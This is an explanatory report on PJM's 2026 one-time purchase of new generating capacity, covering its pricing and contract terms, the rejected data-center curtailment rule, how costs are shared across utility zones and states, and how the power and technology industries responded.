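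Both pass, even though A alone is well over the limit. If A's developer had asked for $670, the average would have been $560 and PJM could not have taken both. The average is weighted by quantity, so 1,000 MW at $650 and 500 MW at $450 would average about $583, which is also over the limit.

Until July, PJM planned to reject every offer above $555. The board changed the limit to an average to give sellers more flexibility while still limiting the total cost to customers. For the July shortfall of 6,831 MW, the limit would be about $1.38 billion a year, part of which sellers would earn from the ordinary auctions anyway. For 630 MW, it would be about $128 million a year.

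Because the limit applies to the average price, PJM can buy an expensive plant that can open early, as long as it finds enough cheaper ones to balance it. But customers no longer get the full savings from a low offer. If one developer offers 500 MW at $450, another can sell 500 MW at $660 without pushing the average over the limit.

PJM estimated that a new gas plant would need $663/MW-day in its first year. If so, at least $108 of that would have to come from energy sales for the plant's offer to fit under the $555 limit.

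### Why each winner gets its own price

Instead of a common clearing price, A would receive $650 and B would receive $450. PJM calls this pay-as-bid.

PJM considered several forms of single price but rejected them. Investors can see from a single price what new capacity is worth, and in a market that runs every year, they can use that information in later decisions. In April PJM wrote that a one-time purchase offers no such benefit, but by June it said only that the benefit was smaller. It also thought that paying each seller's own price was simpler and closer to how private contracts work.

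The June version is easier to accept. Developers and lenders would learn something about the cost of new plants from the results, even if PJM never repeated the exercise. But they could learn much of this from a published list of winning offers.

A stronger argument for PJM's choice is that early plants go first regardless of price, so a single price would let one expensive early plant raise the payment to everyone else. In the example, B would receive $650 instead of $450, which would cost customers another $36.5 million a year.

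That saving assumes B's developer would still offer $450, but PJM acknowledges that sellers will mostly bid their guess at the clearing price instead of their costs. PJM has made the guess easier by publishing the limit. In April it was still considering keeping the limit confidential, because it worried that publishing it would affect private negotiations. A developer negotiating with a data center now knows roughly what PJM might pay.

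PJM doesn't plan to check whether sellers are using market power, although it does so in the base auction. Its main argument is that sellers won't all receive the same price, so no seller can inflate the price for everyone. It adds that taking part is voluntary, so a developer could stay out if its offer were limited.

Both points are true, but neither addresses a seller whose project PJM badly needs. Few plants can open before 2030, and the ranking puts those first, so their owners may face little competition and can ask for far more than their costs. Only the average limit restrains them, and it does so less as other sellers bid lower. PJM would be better protected if many developers competed for a small target, because it could then fill the target using only plants that open in the early years.

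### The contract for differences

The contract for differences compares a winner's agreed price with its capacity auction earnings for that year. In PJM's example, a seller commits 100 MW at $400/MW-day and should end up with $40,000 a day, or $14.6 million a year, whatever the auction price.

| | Auction price of $300 | Auction price of $500 |
|---|---|---|
| Seller earns in the auction | $30,000 a day | $50,000 a day |
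| Contract for differences | Seller receives $10,000 | Seller repays $10,000 |
| Seller keeps | $40,000 a day | $40,000 a day |

The load-serving entities that fund the top-ups would also receive the repayments. This would partly insure them against high capacity prices, in exchange for paying more when prices are low. The present cap, which lasts through 2029/2030, keeps the base auction price below $400, so in auctions under that cap a seller with a $400 contract could receive top-ups but would never owe repayments.

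The contract covers only capacity that the seller has sold in the auction and delivered. If a lower rating meant the plant in the example could provide only 80 MW, the owner would earn $24,000 from an auction at $300 plus a top-up of $8,000, for a total of $32,000. If a higher rating let the plant provide 110 MW, the owner would sell the extra 10 MW at the ordinary auction price.

For each delivery year, PJM would use the average price from all the auctions it holds for that year after the central purchase. Some base auctions will already be over by then, so for those years PJM would use only the smaller follow-up auctions, whose prices can be quite different. The seller's total would stay the same, but the top-up would change. In the example, the top-up would be $100/MW-day at an auction price of $300/MW-day, but $300/MW-day at a follow-up price of $100/MW-day.

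### Why winners must offer at zero

Every winner must offer its committed capacity at a price of zero in each later auction. This means the seller will accept any clearing price, and the contract then brings the seller's revenue to the agreed level.

If the seller could ask for $400 and the auction cleared at $300, PJM would reject the offer. It would then have to buy other capacity to meet the same demand, even though customers had already committed to supporting the new plant. Offering the plants at zero ensures that they count toward the region's supply. It also adds low-priced supply to the auction, which can affect what other sellers receive.

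The plant's owner must offer either the capacity in the commitment or the plant's accredited capacity at the time, whichever is smaller. Once it has sold the capacity, the owner has the same duties as any other capacity seller, including offering electricity in the energy market.

PJM would excuse a plant from an auction if the plant could not be physically ready for the year the auction covers. Without this exception, an owner would have to sell capacity from a plant that was still under construction. PJM would not excuse a plant whose owner wanted to sell its capacity to a neighboring region instead.

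In May, PJM rejected the option of leaving the new plants and the demand they serve out of the ordinary auction. It expected that option to cost about the same.

### Why the contract leaves out energy

A developer would have more certainty if PJM guaranteed its total revenue from capacity, energy and other services. PJM accepts this but rejected such a contract because it would be more complicated, would affect PJM's other markets, and could weaken the owner's incentive to perform well.

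The second reason is a valid objection to the simplest guarantee, under which an owner gets the same total revenue every year and so gains nothing by running the plant when electricity is most valuable or by fixing a fault before a heat wave raises prices. With a capacity-only contract, the owner still earns more by producing more in those hours. PJM could have kept that incentive by basing the energy payment on a standard plant's estimated earnings instead of each owner's actual earnings, but that would have added to the complexity it wanted to avoid.

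Leaving out energy also has a drawback, because developers have to estimate their energy revenue through 2043 before deciding how much to ask for. If a gas turbine needed $663/MW-day in total, a developer who expected to earn the equivalent of $200 from energy would ask for $463. A developer who was more cautious, or whose bank was, might count on only $100 and ask for $563. If energy prices then turned out high, the second developer would keep the extra money, because the contract takes back only excess capacity revenue.

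The choice also affects which technologies can compete. At $555/MW-day, 100 MW of gas turbines accredited at 79% would receive about $16 million a year. If PJM accredited a solar farm at 10%, 100 MW of panels would receive about $2 million, and the developer would have to rely on energy sales or a private contract for nearly all the rest of its revenue. The lower payment reflects how little solar farms can help during a shortage on a dark winter morning. The purchase will therefore suit gas plants, batteries and demand response much better than wind or solar.

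Buying capacity alone was probably more practical for a one-time purchase that PJM hoped to complete within months. PJM has less reason to claim that it is also cheaper for customers, and has published no estimate comparing the two options.

### If a plant is late

A seller that misses its first delivery year receives no capacity payment for the plant and pays a daily charge of 20% of its agreed price until the plant opens. For 100 MW at $400/MW-day, the charge is:

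0.2 × $400 × 100 MW = $8,000 a day, or $2.92 million a year

The same seller loses more in revenue, giving up $14.6 million in guaranteed payments for each year of delay. It cannot recover them later because the commitment still ends in May 2043. If it has also sold the missing capacity in an ordinary auction, it owes that market's penalty too.

These charges may not be enough to stop developers from promising opening dates they don't expect to meet. Because PJM takes the earliest plants first, a developer that expects to open in 2031 could promise 2030 to move up the list. In the example, the year's delay would cost it $2.92 million in charges. It would lose no real income, because it never expected to open in 2030, and it might win a commitment it would otherwise have missed. PJM's main defense is its review of construction schedules, so the quality of that review matters more than it did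 in April, when opening early gave a bidder no advantage.

If a plant is still not open three years after its first delivery year, PJM cancels the rest of the commitment. A developer pays no charge if unfinished grid upgrades are the only reason for the delay. To avoid the charge, it has to show that the plant itself is ready by producing test power and asking PJM for permission to supply capacity temporarily while the upgrades are finished.

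This exception is fair to developers, who usually don't control when a utility finishes its work. But it leaves customers with neither the capacity nor compensation, and upgrades often cause delays. PJM lists the exception only for the charge, so it does not appear to pause the three-year countdown to cancellation.

To make sure it can collect, PJM requires collateral from every bidder, in cash or as a letter of credit from a highly rated bank. The amount equals the late charge for the first three delivery years. With a constant price of $400 for 100 MW, the bidder must post:

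0.2 × $400 × 100 MW × 365 days × 3 years = $8.76 million

PJM returns collateral to unsuccessful bidders. It keeps winners' collateral until their plants have opened and passed a review a year later.

The $8.76 million collateral is small compared with the cost of a power plant. A developer needs about 127 MW of gas turbines to provide 100 MW of accredited capacity at a 79% rating. At recent costs of $2 million to $3 million per megawatt, that plant would cost roughly $250 million to $380 million, so the collateral is 2% to 4% of the total. If turbine prices or grid upgrades added more than $8.76 million to the cost after the results came out, a developer who had not yet spent much on the project could find it cheaper to give up the collateral than to build. PJM might not cancel the commitment until three years after the plant was due, which would be mid-2035 for a plant due in June 2032.

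## What happens to data centers without new supply?

As of early December 2026, PJM has no rule in force that makes data centers without new supply cut their power use before other customers in a shortage. PJM proposed one, called "connect and manage", but FERC rejected most of it on October 9. PJM wanted the rule to protect other customers and to give data centers a reason to sign contracts for new supply.

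### Which data centers the rule would have covered

PJM (2026) filed the final version with FERC on August 13 as the Interim Resource Adequacy Service. It would cover large loads that start operating after June 1, 2027, and later expansions that push a smaller site over the size threshold. The threshold is 50 MW of peak demand, roughly the consumption of 25,000 to 50,000 homes. PJM would count a company's facilities within a mile of each other as one site, so that nobody could avoid the rule by building several 40 MW data centers side by side. Areas where utilities supply themselves would be exempt.

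A data center could avoid the cuts by bringing new capacity of its own, committed for at least ten years. A 600 MW data center with 400 MW of new accredited capacity would have only about 200 MW subject to cuts. PJM would also credit data centers with capacity from the central purchase. Data centers would be subject to cuts only in delivery years when PJM had secured less capacity than its reliability requirement.

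PJM would have recognized a data center's contracted new supply only for delivery years after that supply had sold capacity in one of PJM's auctions. A data center that opened in 2028 and had a contract with a gas plant due in 2031 would have faced the same cuts for three years as one with no contract. The obligation also mentioned only power plants and storage, so a contract with a demand-response aggregator might not have counted.

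### When the cuts would come

PJM would order cuts when it expected too little supply to maintain its reserves or to keep power flows within the limits that prevent cascading outages. It would tell each electric distributor how many megawatts to cut, up to the amount of new large load in its area that lacked new supply. The distributor would choose which customers to cut back under state rules. A data center could reduce its computing or switch to its own generators.

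Grid operators use three levels of energy emergency alert, and level 3 is the most serious. PJM's *Interim Resource Adequacy Service Proposal* (2026) places the new cuts at level 1.

| Alert level | PJM's main steps |
|---|---|
| 1 | Cuts to large loads without new supply (proposed), then the first demand response |
| 2 | Further demand response, maximum output from power plants |
| 3 | Emergency use of backup generators, lower voltage, cutting off customers |

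Most demand-response customers expect PJM to call on them rarely. In the January letter, Mills argued that curtailing data centers first would keep PJM from using demand response so often that it disrupted the business.

Mills expected the cuts to come "infrequently, for limited durations," and to total a limited number of hours a year, but gave no figure. The cuts would probably come more often than blackouts, because PJM would order them at level 1 and cut off other customers only at level 3. The number of hours would depend on the weather and on how short of capacity PJM was that year.

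### The Department of Energy's emergency orders

PJM already had a temporary way to use backup generators in 2026. Under section 202(c) of the Federal Power Act, the US Department of Energy can order power plants to run in an emergency. In May, July and September, the department issued orders that also let PJM direct backup generators to run as a last resort, before or during a level 3 alert.

PJM applied for the July order on July 13. The Department of Energy granted it the next day, and it expired late on July 21, according to the department's *Federal Power Act Section 202(c)* (2026) notice. The department issued the September order on September 1, the day PJM applied, and it lasted until September 8. The notices for these two orders show that PJM had the authority to tell backup generators to run, but not whether it ever did.

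On July 22, nearly 3.9 GW of data centers unexpectedly switched to their own backup generators after a routine disturbance on the transmission system, according to PJM Inside Lines' *PJM Proposes New Rules to Protect Grid Reliability as Data Center Demand* (2026). It was the largest such switch in PJM's history, and it disturbed voltage and frequency well beyond Virginia. The data centers were not responding to an order, and the July order had expired the night before.

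PJM requested these powers before June 2027, when the first delivery year with a capacity shortfall begins. That makes it harder to assume PJM would almost never have used connect and manage, although applying for emergency powers is only a precaution.

### The large-load registry

FERC did accept the registry, a PJM database of existing and new large loads. Load-serving entities have to report the loads they serve, and electric distributors have to supply other information PJM needs to keep the registry accurate. For each large load, the August filing asks for:

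- its location, grid connection points and contacts at the utilities that serve it;
- its peak demand, the date each stage starts and how quickly demand will grow;
- any new capacity it has arranged or received through the central purchase;
- its backup generators, their fuel and any limits in their permits;
- its contracts or service agreements with the load-serving entity.

States, utilities, FERC and the market monitor can see the data, subject to confidentiality rules. PJM plans to publish only totals, by distributor area where possible. Under existing federal rules, deliberately false or misleading reports can bring civil penalties of more than $1.5 million per violation per day.

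The registry had more support than the cuts. In a July poll, 82% of 66 respondents agreed that PJM needed to register large loads if data centers were to pay for the capacity they required. *PJM proposes data center registry with teeth* (Aton, 2026) reported that PJM's board turned down a voluntary version. The Department of Energy wants continuous tracking, and told FERC that knowing whether a project opens, shrinks or disappears would help assign the cost of new plants to the right customers (Howland, 2026, *DOE presses PJM on ratepayer protections from large load costs*).

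Without the curtailment rule, the registry can show which data centers lack new supply, but it doesn't require them to do anything about it.

### How the proposal changed before FERC rejected it

In January the board adapted "connect and manage" from proposals by consumer advocates, state legislators and the Natural Resources Defense Council. It wanted the rules in place by the end of 2026. A task force met five times between March and May before the board combined the issue with the central purchase. On June 30 PJM's members voted on 11 versions, none of which won two-thirds support. The board chose PJM's version on July 27.

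In July the board reversed one of its January decisions and chose to leave data centers without new supply out of future capacity auctions. Mills had written that they should stay in the capacity market because supply was so tight that removing them would probably not lower the price, and they would escape capacity charges at other customers' expense. The board also added payment for data centers that cut their use. PJM proposed a maximum rate and let distributors and states decide who would pay and whether the data centers would receive the money or waive it.

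Data center representatives told PJM that they needed clear curtailment rules before they could finalize contracts for new supply. PJM cited this need when it asked FERC to let the rules take effect on October 12, almost eight months before the first possible cuts.

FERC's decision turned on the two other objections that Howland reported, state authority and possible discrimination.

PJM had argued that the cuts were not discriminatory because new large loads were a separate class, whose growth was causing the shortage, and could avoid the cuts by bringing supply. It also noted that FERC had approved a similar conditional service in the Southwest Power Pool, a grid operator in the central United States. But the starting date is hard to defend on those grounds. A data center that opened in May 2027 would add as much to the shortage as an identical one that opened in July, yet only the second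 would face early cuts. PJM needed a cutoff date, and customers who had already built could fairly say they had relied on the old rules, but that argument concerns fairness to existing customers rather than who causes the shortage.

On the question of state authority, PJM said it would set only the number of megawatts to cut and let distributors and states choose which customers to cut. This weakened the plan because PJM could not guarantee that a distributor would spare a company that had paid for new supply.

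PJM had told FERC it could separate or modify parts of the filing, which made it easier to keep the registry and the definition of a large load.

In November PJM filed another set of large-load rules, which FERC had demanded in June. Howland (2026), in *Grid operators file closely watched large load interconnection reforms at FERC*, reported that PJM proposed to study requests to connect from large loads and power plants together in a one-year review. PJM had said in August that it would also offer a service for large loads willing to limit the power they take from the grid. Because the service would be voluntary, it would put less pressure than connect and manage on large loads that don't choose it.

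### Would the threat have persuaded data centers to buy supply?

Connect and manage should give data centers a reason to pay for new supply that keeps their computers running, because they lose money when the computers stop. Whether a data center would pay depends on how many hours of cuts it expects and what each hour costs.

The hypothetical 600 MW data center in the matching example needs about 564 MW of accredited capacity. Suppose it could sign a contract for new capacity at $555/MW-day, the average limit in the central purchase, when the auction price was $325. The new supply would cost it an extra $230/MW-day:

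$230 × 564 MW × 365 days ≈ $47 million a year

If it did not sign, it would have to cut all 600 MW whenever PJM asked. The table uses an assumed cost of $400 per megawatt-hour for running backup generators and leaves out any payment for the cuts.

| Hours of cuts a year | Cost of running on backup | Loss per megawatt-hour that would justify new supply |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $1.2 million | $15,800 |
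| 20 | $4.8 million | $3,900 |
| 100 | $24 million | $790 |
| 200 | $48 million | $390 |

With working backup generators, the data center would need to expect almost 200 hours of power cuts a year before new supply was cheaper. Without them, 20 hours would be enough if it lost more than about $3,900 for each megawatt-hour it couldn't use. The incentive to pay for new supply is therefore weak if cuts are rare, and weaker if the data center can run on its own generators during them. Paying the data center for the cuts would reduce the incentive further.

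The board knew that companies might respond this way. Mills described the incentive as one "to secure capacity or provide flexibility," and treated a switch to backup power as acceptable. For PJM's operators, a data center that moves 600 MW to its own generators helps as much as one that shuts down, so connect and manage could have worked well in emergencies without leading to any new power plants.

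Backup generators have limits. Permits can restrict their hours, fuel can run out in a long cold spell, and a generator that starts reliably for a short outage may not be suited to running for days. The July 22 switch showed that several gigawatts of data centers could move to backup power quickly, and why PJM would want them to do it in an orderly way. It didn't show how long they could stay on backup. A company with limited backup, or with customers who won't accept interruptions, would have had more reason to pay for new supply.

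Companies could also wait for competitors to pay to fix the shortage. If enough data centers brought new supply, or the central purchase filled the gap, PJM would no longer be short and no one would face cuts. The threat of cuts would fade as the shortage shrank, which is reasonable for a temporary rule but makes the threat a poor basis for a 15-year contract.

Long construction times for power plants also weaken the incentive in the first few years. A data center due to open in 2028 could do little to avoid cuts before the early 2030s except find a battery or another project that was nearly ready.

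FERC's rejection removed the immediate threat while matching was under way. PJM could still file a new version in time for June 2027, since FERC's normal notice period is 60 days. States can also set their own rules for which customers lose power first. Companies planning to operate for decades may well expect such a rule and sign anyway, but they would have to guess its terms.

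## Who would pay, and who carries the risk?

PJM wants data centers to pay for the capacity it buys, but it can bill only companies in the wholesale market. State regulators and private supply contracts determine how much of the charge data centers and households each pay. PJM said the plan's success depends on states protecting retail customers from cost shifts (Howland, 2026, *PJM files backstop auction plan at FERC to meet capacity shortfall*).

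PJM would probably fail if it tried to charge data centers directly, since FERC rejected most of the "connect and manage" proposal partly because the proposal intruded on state authority. Under the Supreme Court's 1986 decision in *Nantahala Power & Light v. Thornburg*, a state cannot stop a utility from recovering a wholesale cost that FERC has approved, but it can decide which customers' rates recover that cost.

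How much this matters depends on who sells the data center its power. In states with retail competition, a data center can choose its own supplier, which can pass on a wholesale charge through their contract. Where one utility sells power to everyone, the utility pays the charge along with the cost of serving households, and only the state's rates can separate the two.

### Three versions of the cost rule

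| | Who gets PJM's bill | What determines each area's share |
|---|---|---|
| April | Electric distributors | The distributor's share of the final target |
| July | Load-serving entities | Forecast large-load additions for summer 2028 minus those for summer 2026 |
| October | Load-serving entities | Firm large-load growth from the actual 2026 summer peak to the 2028/2029 forecast |

All three versions assign the cost to the areas where data centers are growing, an idea PJM (2026) had already presented to its members in February. Only the April version gave distributors some control over the bill, by letting them revise their own targets.

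PJM's *Reliability Backstop Procurement Execution* (2026) illustrates the July rule with invented numbers. PJM adds up what it owes all the selected plants under their contracts for differences and subtracts what any of them owe PJM. In the example, the net cost is $90,000 a day, and an area with 22.5% of the final target pays $20,250 of it.

The area's distributor then tells PJM how many megawatts of the obligation belong to each load-serving entity. An entity with 400 MW would pay $18,000 a day, and one with 50 MW would pay $2,250. The distributor can update this split daily, so if a data center changes supplier, the charge can move to the new supplier. But the area's share stays the same for the full 15 years.

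In August, PJM calculated these initial shares of the 6,831 MW target. The last column assumes PJM pays $230/MW-day more than the market price, the case worked out below.

| Zone | Share | Part of target | Illustrative yearly charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominion (mainly Virginia) | 39.3% | 2,684 MW | $225 million |
| American Electric Power (Ohio only) | 22.4% | 1,527 MW | $128 million |
| Commonwealth Edison (northern Illinois) | 13.0% | 887 MW | $74 million |
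| PPL (Pennsylvania) | 12.0% | 821 MW | $69 million |
| All other zones | 13.4% | 913 MW | $77 million |

Areas with no forecast growth between 2026 and 2028 would pay none of these charges, even if data centers moved there later. Self-supplying utilities would not pay either. Within Dominion's zone, the Northern Virginia Electric Cooperative has the largest share, at 19.1% of the whole target. Its charge in this illustration would be about $109 million a year, not far below that of AEP Ohio, an American Electric Power utility with many more customers.

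The July filing also let distributors opt out if no state regulated their rates and they could not pass the cost to the data centers in their forecast. They needed written support from the governor, the body that sets their rates and the data center. PJM dropped this option in October. It kept a separate opt-out for areas with peak-demand reduction programs in state law, but now requires a plan lasting at least five years, according to PJM Inside Lines.

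### What the October version changes

The July rule measured growth from the forecast for summer 2026, while the October rule measures it from what data centers were using that summer. Suppose a utility had forecast 1,000 MW of large loads for summer 2026 and 2,000 MW for 2028. The July rule would count 1,000 MW of growth. If only 600 MW had arrived by summer 2026 and the other 400 MW was late, the October rule would count 1,400 MW. If the utility had canceled the missing 400 MW, it would lower its 2028 forecast to 1,600 MW, bringing growth back to 1,000 MW.

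The new method charges for delayed projects that still need capacity. It also requires distributors to report firm growth, which should keep many speculative projects out of the calculation.

But distributors now have a reason to report too little. A low number reduces their area's share of the cost, and PJM will recalculate the target using newer information. If the unreported data centers opened anyway, PJM would have bought too little power and customers elsewhere would have paid too large a share. The penalties for false reports to PJM's large-load registry may discourage deliberate underreporting, but distributors can still honestly disagree about which projects are firm.

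### How large the bill could be

The figures here are illustrations, not forecasts, and assume that every plant is open and delivers all its capacity. At the $555/MW-day limit, the whole July shortfall would cost about $1.38 billion a year. If PJM's ordinary auctions cleared at $325/MW-day, the part of that cost above the market price would be:

6,831 MW × ($555 − $325) × 365 days ≈ $573 million a year

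The cost rules described above divide only this $573 million. PJM would collect the other $810 million through its ordinary capacity charges, which all load-serving entities in the auction pay. Households far from any data center would therefore help pay for the new plants even if every state passed its backstop charges to data centers. If the price stayed the same, the extra capacity would raise the July auction's total cost by about 5%.

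The price might well stay at the $325/MW-day cap for a while. On the demand curve for 2028/2029, filling the shortfall exactly would lower the uncapped price to about $444/MW-day, still above the cap. Once supply grew enough to bring the price below the cap, all customers would benefit, including those in areas that paid no backstop charge. A drop of $10/MW-day would save customers about $505 million a year on the amount PJM bought in July, nearly as much as the backstop charge in this illustration.

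A lower market price also makes the backstop charge larger, because the selected plants need bigger top-ups.

| Market price | Total backstop charge | AEP Ohio's area |
|---|---|---|
| $175/MW-day | $947 million a year | $212 million |
| $325/MW-day | $573 million a year | $128 million |
| $450/MW-day | $262 million a year | $59 million |
| $600/MW-day | Refund of $112 million a year | Refund of $25 million |

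If the recalculated target fell to 630 MW, the lowest Jefferies figure Howland reported, the total charge would be about $53 million a year at a market price of $325. The choice of who pays would then affect household bills much less, but it would still set a precedent for later purchases.

### If nobody assigns the cost to data centers

Under the July filing, if a distributor did not assign the charge to particular load-serving entities, PJM would spread it over all demand in the area, including homes and small businesses. PJM acknowledged that where states have no framework for charging data centers, "it is unclear to which customers those costs would be assigned."

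The fallback could make a large difference for a 600 MW data center in AEP Ohio's area. The forecast there includes 2,019 MW of large-load growth, so if all of it arrived, this data center's share of the $128 million would be about $38 million a year. If the distributor instead assigns nothing, and the area's total peak demand is 10,000 MW (an assumed round number), the data center would pay 6% of the charge, or about $7.7 million. Other customers would pay the rest, and a household using 3 kilowatts at the peak would pay about $38 a year.

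That is a small part of most household bills, but it could last until 2043. It would also weaken the data center's reason to sign a private contract for new supply. But the fallback guarantees that PJM can collect the money, which matters to the banks lending to new plants. PJM's October announcement does not mention whether the fallback remains.

Assigning the charge to a load-serving entity may not be enough either. If the entity is a utility that also serves households, the state still has to put the cost into the data center's rate.

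### If the data centers never arrive

A data center canceled before PJM buys anything does little harm, because distributors can leave it out of their reports. After the purchase, PJM owes the selected plants the agreed price whether or not the data centers open.

Under the July rule, the data centers that opened in an area would also pay the share of those that didn't. If only the 600 MW data center opened in AEP Ohio's area, its supplier could face the whole $128 million a year instead of $38 million. A company that feared this might build elsewhere, which would raise the charge for those that stayed. If no data center opened and the distributor had no large loads to name, existing customers would pay the entire charge under the fallback.

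Data centers that arrive later could help, since the distributor could add them to the list and spread the cost over more megawatts. The unused capacity would also make shortages less likely across the region and perhaps lower auction prices. But customers in the area where growth was overestimated would keep paying for capacity that benefits the whole region.

PJM chose to keep an area's share fixed, so the area cannot escape its bill by lowering an optimistic forecast after PJM has bought the plants. The drawback is that households could end up paying for a forecast they had no part in making.

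### If a supplier or a buyer fails

Customers have more protection when a supplier fails to build. They pay no top-up for capacity that never arrives, and while the plant is late, they receive the 20% charge that PJM collects from its owner. In one PJM example, a seller promises 50 MW at $250/MW-day and also sells 49 MW in the ordinary auction at $200. If the plant is late, the seller loses its auction revenue, pays that market's penalty and owes the backstop customers $2,500 a day. Its net loss is $4,460 a day.

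If the seller stops paying and PJM cannot recover the money, customers don't receive those credits. The larger loss is the capacity itself, which PJM has no plan to replace. Everyone would therefore face a higher risk of shortages, and the ordinary auction would have less supply.

If a load-serving entity doesn't pay its backstop charge, PJM would divide the unpaid amount among all the others that owe one, including those in other areas. In the $90,000 example, one company owes $30,000 a day. If it defaulted and its collateral didn't cover the bill, the remaining companies would each pay 50% more, so the one that owed $18,000 would owe $27,000.

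If a data center never opens, customers in the same area are left with its cost. A supplier's bankruptcy, however, can raise costs for data centers several states away.

### Collateral for buyers

To reduce the risk of default, the July filing required load-serving entities to post $1.5 million for each megawatt of their backstop obligation before the delivery year. For the full 6,831 MW, that comes to about $10.2 billion, or about 18 times the $573 million annual charge in the earlier illustration. PJM could reduce the amount as the remaining obligation shrank.

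A 600 MW data center would account for about 454 MW of AEP Ohio's part of the target if all the expected growth occurred. Its supplier would have to post about $681 million in collateral against a charge of $38 million a year. A large utility might be able to post that much, but a small retail supplier probably could not. Either would want the data center to provide the money or a guarantee.

Sellers would have to post much less collateral than buyers. At a constant price of $555/MW-day, a seller would post about $122,000 per megawatt, less than a tenth of the buyer's $1.5 million. Some difference is reasonable because a seller that abandons its plant owes a limited charge, while a buyer is responsible for payments that could last 15 years. But the buyer's exposure depends on the gap between the contract and market prices, and its collateral would cover an average gap of about $274/MW-day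 for all 15 years. That is a cautious assumption, since most plants would have commitments of 11 to 13 years.

The July collateral rules also gave distributors a reason not to assign the charge, which made it harder to charge data centers than to charge everyone in the area. If a distributor assigned the charge to load-serving entities, those entities had to post the $1.5 million per megawatt in collateral. If it assigned nothing and PJM spread the charge across the area, that fixed requirement did not apply, and PJM could ask for collateral only from companies it judged to be an unreasonable credit risk.

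In October PJM proposed a lower uniform rate and new payment terms, though its announcement gave no figure. Howland reported that the consultancy ICF concluded the revised plan reduces utilities' risks. Lower collateral makes it cheaper to serve a data center but leaves the other buyers with more to cover if a load-serving entity defaults.

### If a utility leaves PJM

A transmission owner, the utility that owns an area's high-voltage lines, can withdraw from PJM. If one left during a 15-year commitment, the remaining members could end up paying for plants that PJM had bought partly for the departing area. The July filing covered two cases.

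If an area left PJM with more of the selected generation than it needed, its transmission owner would have to pay to keep the plants available to PJM through a pseudo-tie, an arrangement that lets a grid operator treat an outside plant as one of its own. If a pseudo-tie was impossible, the owner would have to pay the remaining value of the plants' contracts at once or take over the payments.

A transmission owner whose area had more demand than generation would have to pay the area's remaining backstop obligation before leaving. PJM would credit the money to the large loads that stayed. The departing owner could try to recover the cost from its own data centers.

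The filing set a departing utility's payment at the "remaining notional value" of its obligation, which could mean very different amounts. For AEP Ohio's 1,527 MW with ten years left, the full contract price of $555/MW-day comes to about $3.1 billion. Counting only the $230/MW-day top-up gives about $1.3 billion. At the larger figure, the utility would pay for capacity that could still earn money in PJM's auctions.

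PJM relied on a 2008 FERC decision that a departing transmission owner must pay for capacity PJM has already acquired for its area. This is reasonable, because otherwise a utility could let PJM sign long contracts on its behalf and then leave. But the company that owns the lines may not be the one that buys power for the area's customers. Under the July rules, a departing owner could have owed billions of dollars in charges that PJM had been billing to other companies.

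The October version makes load-serving entities responsible for the exit cost instead. Any that leaves PJM must keep paying its backstop charges for the rest of the commitment term. PJM could find it harder to collect from a small supplier that has left its markets than from a utility with power lines.

### What FERC and the Energy Department wanted

Of the three issues FERC set for a hearing in September, cost allocation drew the most attention, according to Howland.

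In October, apparently to address FERC's objections, PJM tied the charge more closely to actual and firm data center growth, lowered the collateral and moved the exit obligation to the companies that pay the charge.

When the Department of Energy backed FERC's order in October, it called for a procurement that relies on accurate, transparent demand information and keeps households and businesses from subsidizing large users. It also wanted large users to be able to build, bring or buy their own capacity. Deputy Energy Secretary James Danly said the reforms would prevent "unjust cost shifts onto existing customers."

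In January the department had said that data center companies would pay for the plants even if they never opened their data centers. PJM's cost rule cannot guarantee that, because a company that never opens its data center has no load-serving entity for PJM to bill. To make such a company pay, a utility or supplier needs a contract that still binds the company if it cancels the project. States can require those contracts.

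### States with special rules for data centers

Several PJM states have already adopted special terms for large loads. Most of these terms deal with the cost of building power lines for data centers that may use less electricity than they requested, so they only partly solve the backstop problem.

A tariff that Ohio's utility commission approved for AEP Ohio in July 2025 requires new data centers larger than 25 MW to pay for at least 85% of the power they say they need each month, even if they use less. The obligation lasts up to 12 years, including a start-up period of up to four years. Companies must show they can afford the payments, and they owe an exit fee if they cancel.

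The tariff protects other customers from paying for unused lines. But AEP Ohio's large customers can buy power from competing suppliers, so a minimum payment for the local grid does not automatically include those suppliers' capacity costs. AEP Ohio would still have to assign the backstop charge to the right suppliers, whose contracts would determine what a data center owed if it closed.

Virginia's State Corporation Commission went further in November 2025 by creating a new rate class, starting in 2027, for Dominion customers of 25 MW or more. These customers must sign 14-year contracts and pay for at least 85% of their contracted transmission and distribution demand and 60% of their contracted generation demand. The generation minimum could help Dominion recover capacity costs from a data center that uses less than planned. The minimum does not cover customers of the Northern Virginia Electric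 Cooperative, even though the cooperative's share of the July target is larger than that of Dominion's own service area.

Indiana's regulator approved similar terms for Indiana Michigan Power in February 2025, but that utility supplies its own capacity and is outside the purchase. A 2025 Maryland law requires the state's investor-owned utilities to propose separate rates for very large customers.

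According to slides that Base Power, a home battery company, presented to PJM, a New Jersey bill, S.731, would charge large data centers for all costs attributable to them, including the cost of the backstop purchase. A data center could avoid the backstop charge by contracting for capacity, or by arranging or paying for programs that reduce other customers' demand. Base Power could profit from such programs.

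The exemption would work only if it matched PJM's rules. If a data center signed a contract early enough for PJM to subtract the supply from its target, New Jersey's share of the purchase would fall too. If the data center signed after PJM had set the shares, the state could excuse it, but PJM would still bill the area the same amount, and New Jersey's other large data centers would have to pay more.

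Data center contracts in Ohio and Virginia could also end before the backstop commitments, which run until May 2043. A data center that starts a 12-year obligation in 2028 could leave in 2040, and one with a 14-year contract could leave in 2042. Other customers could then have to pay for the remaining years, even if the data center had fulfilled its whole agreement.

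## How did the power and technology industries respond?

Few of the companies that commented opposed a one-time purchase of new capacity. Most of the argument was about its terms, especially who would carry the risk if a planned power plant or data center wasn't built. On June 30, 2026, PJM's members voted down the staff's version of the central purchase and endorsed a voluntary version proposed by data center companies and utilities. The vote was advisory, and PJM's board filed a version close to the staff's. Developers had more success with the terms for sellers, which PJM eased considerably between April and July.

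Companies submitted written comments in two rounds. PJM collected the first in February, before it had a plan, and the second alongside a May poll that drew 82 responses, published in PJM's *CIFP* (2026). The poll's percentages are only a rough guide, because 56 responses came from affiliate members, many of them subsidiaries of the same few companies. The power producer Constellation answered under 12 company names.

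### Should PJM wait for private contracts?

The April plan allowed six months for private negotiations before PJM bought anything. Competitive Power Ventures (CPV), a power plant developer, wanted to skip these negotiations. In a May 4 presentation, CPV (2026) called for a central purchase starting in September 2026, with contracts awarded in December.

CPV thought private contracts belonged in PJM's long-term reforms. It argued that a true backstop shouldn't rely on them, because nobody knew how many deals companies would sign and the shortage was growing. It said PJM should immediately secure every project that was ready to break ground.

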